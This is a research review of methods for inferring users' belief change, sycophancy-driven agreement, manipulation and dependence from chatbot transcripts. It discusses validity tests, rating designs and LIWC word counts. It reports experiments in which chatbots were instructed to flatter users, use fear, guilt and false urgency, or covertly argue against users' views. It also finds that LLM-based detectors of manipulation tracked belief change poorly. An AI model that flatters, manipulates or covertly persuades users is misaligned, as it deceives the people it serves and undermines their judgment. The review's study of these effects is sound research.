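# Inferring belief change and undue influence in users of AI systems from the language of their conversations

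## What is being inferred, and from what

People talk to AI chatbots about their health, money, marriages and politics, and some of them come away thinking differently. Researchers are increasingly trying to infer from the text of these conversations whether the user came to believe something new, agreed because the chatbot flattered them, or began to rely on it in a way they now find hard to stop. These researchers are mostly psychologists and computer scientists, and some work for the companies that run the chatbots.

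Researchers are drawn to text because there is so much of it, and the usual way to learn what people believe, asking them, is slow. For Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, asked 10,101 participants about their beliefs across nine experiments. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, rated 1.5 million conversations from about a week of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, without surveying anyone. Transcripts also cover users who would not agree to answer a survey. But the words in a transcript usually fit several different explanations of what the person who wrote them was thinking.

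Take an invented case. A man asks a chatbot whether he should repair his eleven-year-old car or replace it, and mentions that he is leaning towards replacing it. The chatbot answers that the repair costs 900 euros, that a new car would lose several times that in value in its first year, and that this particular fault rarely comes back. "You're right, I hadn't thought of that," he types. Then he asks for a lentil soup recipe. At least five states of mind fit his reply:

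- He has changed his mind and will have the car repaired.
- He is being polite. Agreement costs him nothing, and many people keep up their manners with a machine.
- He is tired of the subject. Conceding a point is a standard way of getting a stalled conversation moving again, and the soup may be what he really wanted.
- He thought so all along, and put the case for a new car only to see whether it would stand up.
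- He is playing a part. He might be testing the chatbot, or writing a scene, or asking for a brother-in-law whose car it is.

Social psychologists knew of this problem long before chatbots. Kelman (1953), in *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction*, described people who conform outwardly to the norms of their group without really accepting them. He went on to distinguish compliance (agreeing aloud while privately keeping one's doubts) from identification (adopting a view because of one's tie to the person who holds it) and internalization (adopting it as one's own). Any of the three could lead a user to type the man's sentence. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, recalls that he first tested the model on persuasive messages, a setting close to the one considered here.

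### The terms, and how they come apart

A *belief* is something a person holds true, and *confidence* is how firmly they hold it. Studies often combine the two into one number. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), participants rated a conspiracy theory from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). *Belief change* is a difference in either belief or confidence between the start and end of a conversation, and confidence often changes when the belief does not. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of cases, while in 28.7% they kept their view and became more confident in it after the AI confirmed it. Looking only for switches would miss these more frequent cases.

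*Persuasion* is belief change caused by the conversation, whether the means were fair or not. Beliefs also change for other reasons, such as a talk with a neighbour, and ratings vary by chance. Costello and colleagues kept only people who rated their conspiracy theory at 50 or above. Some of those people will have scored high by chance and will score lower the second time, whatever happens in between. To account for this, the researchers had 203 participants talk with the AI about something irrelevant, such as cats and dogs, and then rate the conspiracy theory again.

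*Expressed agreement* means words in which a user accepts what the chatbot said, whether or not the user believes it. The man with the car may have expressed agreement without changing his mind. Other users argue until the last message and change their minds later that night, so their transcripts are full of disagreement.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to affirm or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose calling a response sycophantic if it meets all three of these conditions. The user gives a cue, such as an opinion or a flattering picture of themselves; the response shifts towards that cue; and the shift compromises what they call epistemic integrity, for example because the model leaves a doubtful premise unexamined or drops a caveat. Warmth, politeness and honest agreement do not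 count by themselves. The conditions do not cover how the user reacts, so a chatbot can be sycophantic towards someone who ignores it. The experiment in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) also treats sycophancy as a property of the model. Its most sycophantic chatbot is given written instructions, before any user types, to agree with whatever the user states, never to contradict, and to back down when the user pushes back.

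In the exchange about the car, the user agreed with the model, whereas in sycophancy the model agrees with the user. The effect of sycophancy on the user is easy to confuse with plain persuasion. *Sycophancy-driven agreement* is agreement or added certainty that the user would not have reached if the model had not been sycophantic. If the chatbot had called a new car a brilliant idea and the man had answered "exactly, I knew it", that might be sycophancy-driven agreement, but he might have been just as sure after an honest answer. A single transcript cannot settle the question because it doesn't show how he would have responded to a model that wasn't sycophantic.

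*Undue influence* is influence that is hidden, exploits a weakness or displaces the person's own judgment. Most of the literature calls it manipulation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities in beliefs, desires or emotions. Akbulut and colleagues contrast it with rational persuasion, where the goal is open and the person can weigh the evidence. Persuasion without undue influence is easy to find. Costello and colleagues told one group in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and the dialogues still reduced their belief in the conspiracy theories. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. Undue influence can also occur without any belief change. For example, a false countdown can rush a man into ordering a food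 supplement that he still thinks is useless.

*Dependence* is reliance on a chatbot that the user finds hard to reduce and that displaces other support or the user's own judgment. A woman who can no longer send an email without first showing it to a chatbot is dependent on it, even if its advice is accurate and it has never flattered her or changed her opinion of anything. Studies tend to measure something milder. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received sycophantic advice about a personal conflict became less willing to repair it, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. These effects on users are worrying, but they don't show that people would find it hard to use the model less.

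### What the chatbot did, what the user said, what happened in the user

Much of the confusion in this field comes from failing to distinguish between the chatbot's behaviour, the user's language and the user's state. Researchers mostly observe one of the first two, because both are in the transcript, and then report a conclusion about the user's state, which the transcript doesn't record.

Almost all work on sycophancy studies the model rather than the user. The benchmarks described in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) are typical. SYCON Bench tracks how quickly a model abandons its position under repeated user pressure, and ELEPHANT measures how much a model validates users' desired self-image. These may be good measures of models, but a high score doesn't show whether any user believed the flattery.

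Akbulut and colleagues measured both the model's manipulative conduct and its effects on participants in the same conversations, and their results show how loosely the two can be connected. They gave the model a covert goal in two conditions, but instructed it to use manipulative tactics in only one. On public policy topics, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt or false urgency, when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Participants in the two conditions did not differ significantly in how often their beliefs strengthened or flipped, or in whether they signed a petition or donated money. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with a lower chance of belief change, though the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they ran. The lack of a significant difference does not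 establish that the two conditions were equally effective, and the instruction to manipulate did make the model more effective for some outcomes in the finance and health experiments. The chatbot's conduct is therefore relevant to its effect on people but a poor proxy for it, to a degree that depends on the subject.

The user's own words are more direct evidence of what the user believes, but they can go out of date within minutes. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked participants for a new rating after every message from the chatbot. The participants fell into two groups of similar size, one of which barely moved. The other moved mostly early on, then drifted part of the way back, and ended up with an average shift about eleven times as large. A user who says "you're right" after the second message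 could therefore mean it, but no longer fully believe it by the end of the conversation.

Sharma and colleagues handle the gap more carefully than most. They rate conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leaves users with distorted beliefs, value judgments that are not their own, or actions at odds with their values. They rate potential because people's values and later actions seldom show in a chat. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. Separately, they looked for evidence of harm that had already happened, such as a user acting on a false belief, and found signs of actually distorted beliefs in 0.048%. They regard their figures for actual harm as probably lower bounds, since people who act on bad advice may never return to the chat to mention it. That is reasonable if the positive labels are correct, but about five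 false positives per ten thousand conversations would be enough to produce the entire 0.048%.

### Instruments, and the tests they have to pass

Any such measure depends on *linguistic markers*, countable or ratable features of text that researchers take as signs of a psychological state. Three kinds of instruments are used to detect them.

A *dictionary measure* counts words from a fixed list, as the program LIWC does. The score might be the share of a user's words that express certainty.

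An *embedding measure* uses vectors, long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of words or texts, so that similar meanings are close together. A researcher can compare these vectors to calculate, for instance, whether a user's messages become more similar in meaning to the chatbot's over a conversation.

An *LLM rater* is a large language model that labels messages or whole conversations according to a written rubric. Sharma and colleagues' rubric for reliance has four levels, from a user who has the chatbot as one tool among many to one who cannot function without it.

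Whichever instrument produces the score, we need to know how well the score measures what it is named after, which is called its *construct validity*. Psychologists have broken this question into smaller ones that can be answered with data.

The first requirement is reliability. The same text should get the same score each time, because a score that changes when the text has not changed cannot be tracking the person who wrote it. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) ran 15 call-centre conversations through three language models four times each, asking for a large set of ratings of the callers' states and the course of the calls. Of 213 metrics, 31 met their criteria for stability. The sample was small and consisted of Polish telephone audio, so the proportion may not carry over to typed chats with newer models.

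Convergent validity means that two different instruments meant to measure the same state agree. If a word count and an LLM rater both rank the same users as most certain, that is evidence that both measure certainty. Krzemińska and colleagues use agreement between models from different vendors as a version of this test, but it is a fairly weak one, since models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistakes.

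Discriminant validity is the opposite requirement, that a score should *not* follow a related quality too closely. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents an eight-item questionnaire on which people who read a conversation rate the chatbot. Scores correlated with the chatbot's perceived empathy at 0.32 in one sample and 0.24 in another. Squaring these correlations shows that the two ratings share about 10% and 6% of their variation, so the scale overlaps with perceived empathy but does not simply measure it. (The paper uses "discriminant validity" for a different result, that the scale separates chatbots prompted to flatter from chatbots prompted to challenge, which psychologists more often call a known-groups test.) For measures of users, the related quality to worry about is politeness, because a "belief change" score that rises whenever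 someone writes "great point, thanks" is measuring politeness instead.

A score has criterion validity if it matches a *criterion*, an independent measurement of the state itself. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people rate a belief before and after a conversation with a chatbot, which in some conditions was steering them towards a hidden goal. They then scored every conversation with prompts from four published frameworks for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Eight of the nine resulting scores had no significant correlation with how far people's beliefs had moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5, correlated at 0.137, which corresponds to less than 2% of the variation. One fairly old model, GPT-4o, did all the scoring, and a stronger one might do better. The detectors failed here as measures of belief change, but they may still be good at recognising manipulative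 language, which is what they were designed to do.

Incremental validity, or whether the text adds anything to what was already known, is the test that people most easily forget. Shen and colleagues ran one such comparison. They asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the transcript and the opening rating, and the predicted changes correlated with the real ones at between 0.38 and 0.46. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores took GPT-4o from 0.460 to 0.453, and only one of the four models improved noticeably. So a personal profile adds little once a model has the transcript. Anyone arguing for a transcript measure has to test how much the transcript adds to the opening rating, because the opening rating alone predicts change. A person who starts at 95, for example, can fall 95 points but rise only 5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the opening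 rating alone yields a correlation of 0.40 and the rating plus the transcript yields 0.46. Squared, those are 16% and 21% of the variation, so the transcript adds five percentage points. Reporting only the 0.46 would credit the transcript with all 21.

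## Measuring the belief itself, so that language can be checked against it

To check a language measure against what people believe, researchers must first measure those beliefs. The simplest way is to ask people after a chat how much it influenced them. The 304 participants in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* rated the influence of each AI reply they read from 0 to 100. Replies in a neutral tone averaged 63 and replies in a very confident tone averaged 62, so participants reported that the two tones influenced them about equally. Yet only the neutral tone made them more likely to change sides than a hesitant tone did. Moore and colleagues warn of another problem, response substitution, in which people answer a different question from the one they were asked. For example, a participant asked "did this change your mind?" may use the answer to express how they feel about the topic.

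Researchers can instead ask people what they believe only once, at the end. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compares the average opinion of people who had a persuasive conversation with that of a control group who did not. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so the difference at the end is the effect of the conversation. But the averages don't show whose opinions changed, and a language score based on one person's transcript has to be checked against that person's change in opinion.

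### Ratings before and after

Two ratings give each person a change score. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, participants rated a factual claim or an opinion on a slider from 0 to 100, read one AI reply, and rated it again. The slider would not stop at 50, so everyone had to take a side. The researchers subtracted 50 from each rating, so that its sign gives the side and its size the strength, and then computed two measures:

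- *Belief switch* is 1 if before × after is negative, and 0 otherwise.
- *Belief shift* is a × (after − before), where a is 1 if the AI supported the statement and −1 if it opposed it.

Counting only switches can miss large changes in belief. If, after reading an opposing reply, one hypothetical person goes from 30 to 10 and another goes from 5 to −5, only the second counts as changed, although the first moved twice as far. The choice of measure affected the study's own results. Very confident replies moved people further towards the AI's position than hesitant ones did (13.2 points against 10.6), but did not make them significantly more likely to switch.

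In 19.3% of cases, people moved away from the AI's position, partly because some had misidentified it. After each reply, participants said which side they thought the AI had taken, and 9.8% of the time they were wrong. They moved away from the AI's real position in 75% of those cases, compared with 13% of the rest. Any criterion that scores movement relative to an AI's position will contain errors of this kind unless researchers ask a similar comprehension question. The study cannot test a language measure because participants never typed anything to the AI.

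Change scores are also subject to regression to the mean, the fall already noted among people selected for their high ratings. Suppose, for illustration, that ratings of a claim average 50 and that a tenth of their variance is due to chance. People who rate it at 90 will have a true average of about 86, so their next rating will average about four points lower.

The first rating may also depend on what participants did just before it. In the usual procedure for conspiracy dialogues, people explain their evidence for a theory before rating their belief in it, and explaining the evidence might raise or lower their confidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues had 137 people give the rating first. Belief in this group fell by 10.3 points, compared with 10.9 in the usual order. For another group, the researchers left each person's own evidence out of the statement they rated, in case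 people were only conceding that a particular piece of evidence was wrong, and belief fell by 13.3 points. The comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so they rule out a large artefact but could have missed a small one.

### A control conversation

In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 14.6 points after conversations about it and by 1.4 points after control conversations about subjects such as cats and dogs. Of the participants who started above the midpoint of the scale, 75 of 324 ended below it after discussing the theory, compared with 3 of 197 in the control group. Regression to the mean, being asked more than once and the day's news therefore account for about a tenth of the 14.6-point fall.

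Control transcripts can also be used to check a language score for false positives, though researchers seldom mention this. Belief ratings shift a little in the control group too, but a chat about cats contains no argument against a conspiracy theory. If the score indicates persuasion there, it is picking up something else, perhaps politeness.

A control group of this kind does not remove demand effects, which arise when participants guess what the researchers hope to see and oblige them. Someone who has just spent eight minutes hearing that the moon landings were real can guess what answer would please the researchers, while someone who talked about cats has no such clue. In two of Costello and colleagues' conditions, mentioned earlier, belief fell by 9.1 points when the AI's aim was announced in advance and by 10.9 points when it was not, which is not a detectable difference. This is weak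 evidence against demand effects, because an announcement could make some people more obliging and others more stubborn.

The condition in which the AI had to persuade without facts or arguments is more informative. The AI still told people that their theory was false, so they could guess the hoped-for answer about as easily as in the usual condition, but belief fell by only 3.8 points. If people felt similar pressure to give that answer in both conditions, then this pressure, deference to the AI and regression to the mean together explain at most about a third of the usual fall.

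Even with a good control group, a study can estimate only the average effect of the conversations. If one participant's belief rating falls 20 points, nobody can say how much it would have fallen anyway. A single transcript can therefore be labeled with belief change, but persuasion can be inferred only for groups.

### Whether the change lasts

The best-known design with a follow-up comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, GPT-4 Turbo condensed it into one statement, and participants rated their belief in that statement. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 60% of participants to three rounds of conversation with an AI that argued against the theory, and the rest to a conversation about a neutral topic. They asked participants to rate the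 statement again immediately afterwards, after 10 days and after two months. Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and by 12.3 points more in a second experiment. It had not measurably risen again after two months. Some people did not answer the follow-ups, so the researchers repeated the analysis assuming that all of these people had returned to their opening rating, and still found an effect of 12.7 points.

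These figures come from the original paper, whose data were later found to contain errors. Meagan Phelan, writing for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the authors had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a code-merging error had put spliced rows into the public dataset. *Science* issued an expression of concern, and according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the authors say a reanalysis supports their findings. In September 2026 they added corrected files to the public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), with samples of 748 and 1,346. The revised abstract still reports a fall of about 20% that persisted at two months. The point estimates above may have changed slightly, but the design is still worth copying.

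Other effects fade faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a political conversation remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that when the researchers recontacted participants in September 2026, the AI's effects had shrunk substantially and those of human persuaders were no longer detectable. It isn't clear why the conspiracy results lasted so much longer, but perhaps people retain a specific fact about a specific theory more easily than a general impression of a policy.

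A rating taken the same afternoon is a poor measure of lasting belief. A language measure checked only against immediate ratings may be detecting the part of the change that fades. Follow-up ratings also reduce demand effects, since people have less reason to please a chatbot they last talked to two months ago.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured beliefs over a long period of fairly ordinary use. They built their own chatbot, gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it, and then instructed it to argue against some users' views of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Participants answered one question about the policy every week and three at the end. After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and none of the seven weekly comparisons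 showed a detectable effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

The main obstacle was that 40% of the people with the persuasive chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. Paid experiments produce plenty of belief change for a language measure to detect, but the measure is harder to validate on everyday chats, where almost all the variation in people's attitudes will have other causes.

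### Ratings at every turn

With only two ratings, a researcher cannot tell which of a user's messages accompanied the change in belief. PersuasionTrace, a framework by Moore and colleagues, makes this possible by collecting repeated ratings. If a user types "fair point", the researcher can check whether the rating changed at that message and whether the change lasted. Of the designs that rely on ratings, this one suits language measures best because individual messages can be compared with the ratings.

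The evidence from it so far is thin. The two groups mentioned earlier, participants who barely moved and those who moved strongly, had 44 and 40 people, who all discussed one proposition, that social media are making people stupid. The researchers set their clustering algorithm to look for two groups, so it would have returned two whatever the data, and they acknowledge that overall movement largely drives the split. The control arm had nine conversations. The researchers also filled some arms by quota at different times, so comparisons between them are weaker than in a fully randomised trial.

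Asking people to rate a belief repeatedly may also change the belief. As Moore and colleagues point out, people who rate their belief every minute or two may settle on an answer and stick to it. They may also pay closer attention to their own opinion than a normal user would, which could affect what they type. Researchers could check for these effects by randomly assigning some participants to give ratings at every turn and others only at the start and end, then comparing the two groups' final ratings and language.

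### What people do

All these designs depend on what people say about themselves. Behaviour is harder to fake out of politeness, particularly when it requires effort or sacrifice. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of behaviour, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults in the UK. Each participant talked with an AI model for about seven minutes. In the treatment groups, the model tried to persuade them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. In the control group, it discussed a neutral subject such as recycling. To sign, people had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

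In the first study, persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points. People also donated 4.9 percentage points more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition, and were 11.3 points more likely to leave money with it when they could switch to another charity. They clicked a button to raise money slightly more often, but that result depended on a single petition. In the second study, signing rose by 19.7 points. The same conversations raised support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations.

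Hackenburg and colleagues then asked whether the conversations that changed attitudes most also got the most people to sign. In the first study, the effects on attitudes and on signing correlated at 0.05 across 15 persuasive conditions, which combined five AI models with three kinds of prompt. In the second study, they correlated at 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

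Information seems to explain much of the gap. Attitudes moved more where participants said they had learned more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two studies), but signing did not rise more (−0.15 and −0.16). Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would sign raised it by 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did.

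The missing correlation is weak evidence because it rests on few conditions. With 15 conditions, an observed correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.55, and with eight conditions, 0.18 is compatible with −0.60 to 0.79. The strategies also differed by only 7.5 points in their effect on signing, so sampling error could easily change their order. And because the correlation is across conditions, people whose attitudes changed may still have been more likely to sign than others in the same condition. The results on learning and on prior supporters are stronger evidence that attitudes and actions can respond to different things.

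This is a serious limitation for a language measure validated only on attitudes. Suppose a text score correlates with attitude change at 0.50, and attitude change does not correlate with action at all. The text score's correlation with action could then be anything from −0.87 to 0.87, so the validation gives no evidence about whether the score predicts action.

A measure trained on attitude change would probably miss some of a chatbot's influence on what people do. Phrases like "I didn't know that" should be good markers of attitude change, which closely follows learning, but poor markers of whether anyone will act. For example, a woman who has opposed factory farming for years might sign a petition because a chatbot asked her when she would do it. Her attitude is the same before and after, and her transcript is full of agreement from the first message. The measure would probably score her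 at zero, even though the chatbot got her to sign. Researchers have to validate a score against people's actions before they can claim that it tracks influence on those actions.

What people write for others may also differ from what they believe. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), an AI argued either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. It changed beliefs substantially in both directions. But when participants wrote mock social media posts, arguments against the theory had a large effect on the posts, while arguments for it had little. A text measure built on those posts could work well for people who had come to doubt a conspiracy theory but miss many of those who had started to believe one.

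### How high a correlation can go

Attitude change is a noisy criterion even where it is the right one. Suppose each rating is a true belief plus random error, and ratings vary as much after the conversation as before. Suppose also that the errors are equally large both times and unrelated to each other or to the belief. Let r_xx be the reliability of a single rating, meaning the share of its variance that is not error, and let r_12 be the correlation between the first and second ratings.

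If a single rating has a variance of 1, the difference between two ratings has a variance of 2(1 − r_12). The two errors contribute 2(1 − r_xx) of that. The rest, 2(r_xx − r_12), is real variation in how far people moved. Dividing it by the total gives

reliability of the change score = (r_xx − r_12) / (1 − r_12)

If each rating has a reliability of 0.90 and the two ratings correlate at 0.80, the reliability of the change score is (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or 0.50. The change score is much less reliable than either rating because subtraction removes most of what the ratings have in common but keeps the errors of both.

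Noise in a criterion lowers every correlation with it by a factor equal to the square root of its reliability. If observed change has a reliability of 0.50, even a text measure that tracked true change without error would correlate with it at only √0.50, or about 0.71. A more realistic text measure, with a reliability of 0.80 and a true correlation of 0.60 with real change, would show 0.60 × √(0.80 × 0.50), or 0.38, which looks low if compared with 1.00 instead of 0.71. Dividing by 0.71 corrects for noise in the criterion, but it doesn't make a bad measure good. In Shen and colleagues' data, the persuasiveness rating correlated with belief change at 0.137, which the correction would raise to only 0.19.

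The ceiling on the correlation depends on how much people differ in how far their beliefs move. If a conversation lowered everyone's belief by exactly 15 points, it would be highly persuasive, but the change score would have a reliability of zero because all the measured differences in change would be error. In Costello and colleagues' data, change varied widely between people. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, ratings had a standard deviation of 15.6 before the standard dialogue and 24.6 after it, and the published confidence interval implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 21. If error made up a tenth of the variance in the opening ratings, and the closing ratings contained the same amount of error, the change score had a reliability of about 0.89 and the ceiling was about 0.94. A weak correlation in a dataset like that would be hard to attribute to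 error in the ratings.

Researchers can also raise the ceiling by asking more questions. In the example with a reliability of 0.50, averaging three equally good questions at each point instead of one would raise the reliability of the change score to 0.75 and the ceiling to 0.87. Adding questions is also cheaper than recruiting more participants, which would make the estimate more precise without raising the ceiling.

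The ceiling applies only if the text measure's errors are unrelated to the errors in the ratings. Someone who by chance gives an opening rating five points too high will tend to show a fall that is five points too large. An LLM rater that sees the opening rating can therefore predict part of this error along with the real change, which makes the rater look more accurate than it is.

### Whether self-report deserves to be the standard

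The calculation treats errors in the ratings as random, but a sceptic will say that many are not, and that self-reports are therefore not an independent check on language. Someone who types "you've convinced me" out of politeness may move the slider for the same reason. The text and the rating would then agree because both reflect politeness, and the correlation between them would be too high.

I think the objection is right about any single rating taken straight after a chat. The usual reply is that several imperfect measures are better than none if they are imperfect in different ways. An immediate rating may reflect politeness. A survey two months later is much less likely to, but other events will have intervened. A signature takes some effort, though some people don't sign because they dislike giving out an email address. If a text score predicted all three, that would be hard to explain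 by politeness.

Nutrition researchers never know exactly what people ate, so they estimate how well a measure tracks the truth by comparing it with two others. The same method applies here if the text score, the rating and the survey all reflect the same underlying change and their errors are unrelated. The correlation of the text score with the true change is then the square root of (text–rating × text–survey) / (rating–survey), where each term is the correlation between two of the measures. With invented correlations of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.60, respectively, the result is 0.48.

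If politeness raises both the text score and the immediate rating, the 0.40 and the resulting estimate are both too high. A researcher could replace the immediate rating with a second delayed survey. The two surveys would probably share some errors, which would raise the figure in the denominator and make the estimate too low, but an underestimate is safer here than an overestimate. Signing a petition cannot simply replace one of the surveys, because the method assumes that all the measures reflect the same change, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt that attitudes and actions do.

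## Counting words: how dictionary measures work and what they have been shown to measure

Once researchers have a good measure of belief, they need a score from the transcript to compare with it. The oldest way to get one is to count words. Most psychologists who do this use Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that James Pennebaker and his colleagues have revised since the 1990s. LIWC is cheap, and anyone can check most of its scores by hand. Psychologists have tested it mainly as a measure of emotion, and the results give little reason to expect that it can detect a change of belief in a single user.

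### How LIWC scores a text

LIWC contains a list of words for each category it measures, such as anger or certainty. The 2015 version has nearly 6,400 words, word stems and emoticons (McDonnell, Owen and Bantum, 2020, *Identification of Emotional Expression With Cancer Survivors*). The program looks up every word of a text in these lists. A stem such as "parent*" matches any word that begins with "parent", and one word can belong to several categories. "Cried", for example, counts towards sadness, negative emotion, verbs and a focus on the past. The score for each category is the percentage of words in the text that match it.

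Suppose the man with the old car had typed: "I never thought of that. Maybe I should keep the old car then. I guess my mechanic will be happy." The message has 20 words, so each match adds five percentage points.

| Category | Matches | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First-person singular | I, I, I, my | 20% |
| Tentativeness | maybe, guess | 10% |
| Certainty | never | 5% |
| Insight | thought | 5% |
| Positive emotion | happy | 5% |
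| Affiliation | none | 0% |

These categories follow the 2001 version, except for affiliation, which was added later. *Are implicit motives revealed in mere words?* (Schultheiss, 2013) gives example words for that version. (The 2022 version, LIWC-22, puts "never" in a category for all-or-none words, separate from certitude.) Three of the nine matches are misleading. "Never" refers to something the man had failed to consider, not to how sure he is. "Thought" refers to something he hadn't done, and the mechanic, not the man, will be happy. The scores are also very sensitive to single words, since one more "maybe" would raise tentativeness from 10% to 14%.

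LIWC also produces summary scores, which combine several categories and compare the result with a reference collection of texts. Tone is the simplest, a percentile based on the share of positive words minus the share of negative words. Clout is meant to reflect status and confidence. People of higher rank tend to say "I" less and "we" more, to hedge less and to ask fewer questions. Authenticity is based on experiments in which people who told the truth said "I" more often than people who lied. LIWC's makers have not published the exact formulas for clout and authenticity, so other researchers cannot calculate these scores by hand.

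### Why anyone would count these words

The theory behind most of the categories is that people's words reflect what they are paying attention to. The certainty and tentativeness categories are the most closely related to belief change, because belief change includes changes in confidence. A user who starts with "maybe" and "I guess" and ends with "definitely" may have become surer, but people also hedge to be polite.

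Tentative words can also correlate with qualities that seem unrelated to doubt. Schultheiss measured students' motives for power, achievement and affiliation from stories they made up about pictures. Students who used more tentative words scored lower on all three motives, in both an American and a German sample. The coding rules don't explain this, since "perhaps he wants to blackmail his boss" counts as a sign of the power motive with or without the "perhaps".

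Insight words, such as "think", "know" and "consider", are supposed to show that someone is working something out. A user who is being persuaded might well use more of them. But "I think" is also a common hedge, so the insight score could rise because a user is becoming less sure.

First-person pronouns are a sign of attention to oneself and, according to the findings on rank, of lower status, so a researcher might expect users who defer to a chatbot to say "I" more. Affiliation words, such as "friend" and "we", are meant to reflect a wish for closeness, which could matter for people who treat a chatbot as a companion. Emotion words might show that an appeal to fear has worked or that someone is distressed. Psychologists have tested emotion words far more than the other categories.

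### Do emotion words mean what the lists assume?

McDonnell and colleagues tested the lists on 165,754 words that 63 women with breast cancer had posted in an online support group. Trained coders marked the words that expressed emotion in context, about 18 in every thousand. LIWC's 2015 version counted 61 per thousand as emotional. These included 90% of the words the coders had marked, but the coders had marked only 27% of the words LIWC counted. The 2001 version, which has shorter lists, did slightly better, with 33% of its words also marked by the coders.

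The figure of 27% is probably too harsh. The coders marked only the word that best captured the emotion in a sentence, so the test may have counted it as an error when LIWC picked out a second emotional word. *The Language of Well-Being* (2020) describes a more lenient test, in which three people judged about 30% of 1,000 uses of LIWC's emotion words to be wrong. Words like "great", "pretty" and "like" cause many of these errors, because people often use them without expressing emotion.

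False matches distort comparisons between texts because they are more common in some topics than in others. Someone who writes about a "great deal" on a "pretty good" car will seem happier than someone who writes about a tax form. If the conversation then moves from the car to the tax form, the score will fall even if the user's mood has not changed.

*Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion* (Munin, Ong and colleagues, 2025) compared LIWC and four other dictionaries with people's own reports of how positive they had felt. The correlations depended heavily on what people were doing. They were between 0.51 and 0.64 in 193 recordings of people telling a camera about some of the best and worst events of their lives, and between 0.07 and 0.20 in 602 written accounts of rejecting someone socially. In conversations of about half an hour between strangers, no correlation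 held up in both samples (1,455 and 1,856 transcripts).

The correlations are probably high in large part because of the task. If you ask people for their best and worst memories, some will talk about weddings and others about funerals, and a list of emotion words will easily separate the two. The 193 recordings also came from only 49 people, so part of the correlation reflects the difference between one person's happy and sad stories. By contrast, a user who changes her mind about nuclear power is discussing the same topic before and after.

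Munin and colleagues also suggest that the results in conversations may have been weak because people cannot accurately report their feelings over half an hour. This is possible, since memories of an experience depend heavily on its most intense moment and its end, but the dictionaries also failed to match what people reported feeling at the moment the conversation ended. Four of the five measures of positive language did correlate with happy facial expressions in both samples, though never above 0.26. People smile at strangers out of politeness and probably choose pleasant words for the same reason. If so, a dictionary applied to chatbot conversations may be measuring politeness rather than feelings.

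Studies of social media also find weak relationships. *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) found correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 between emotion words and measured emotion in 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the variation. *Sharing feelings online* (Settanni and Marengo, 2015) found that Italian Facebook users who were more depressed or anxious expressed negative emotion more often. Such relationships may help to describe a population, but they are of little use for judging how one person feels on a given day.

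### Differences between people and changes within a person

Most of these correlations compare one person with another, whereas belief change happens within a person. A relationship can exist at one level and not the other. A woman who hedges everything she says may be just as sure of her opinions as her blunt brother. If many people are like these two, tentative words will be a poor guide to who is more confident. But the woman might still hedge less than usual whenever she becomes surer, so the same words could track changes in her confidence. A score can also distinguish people well but stay the same when they change.

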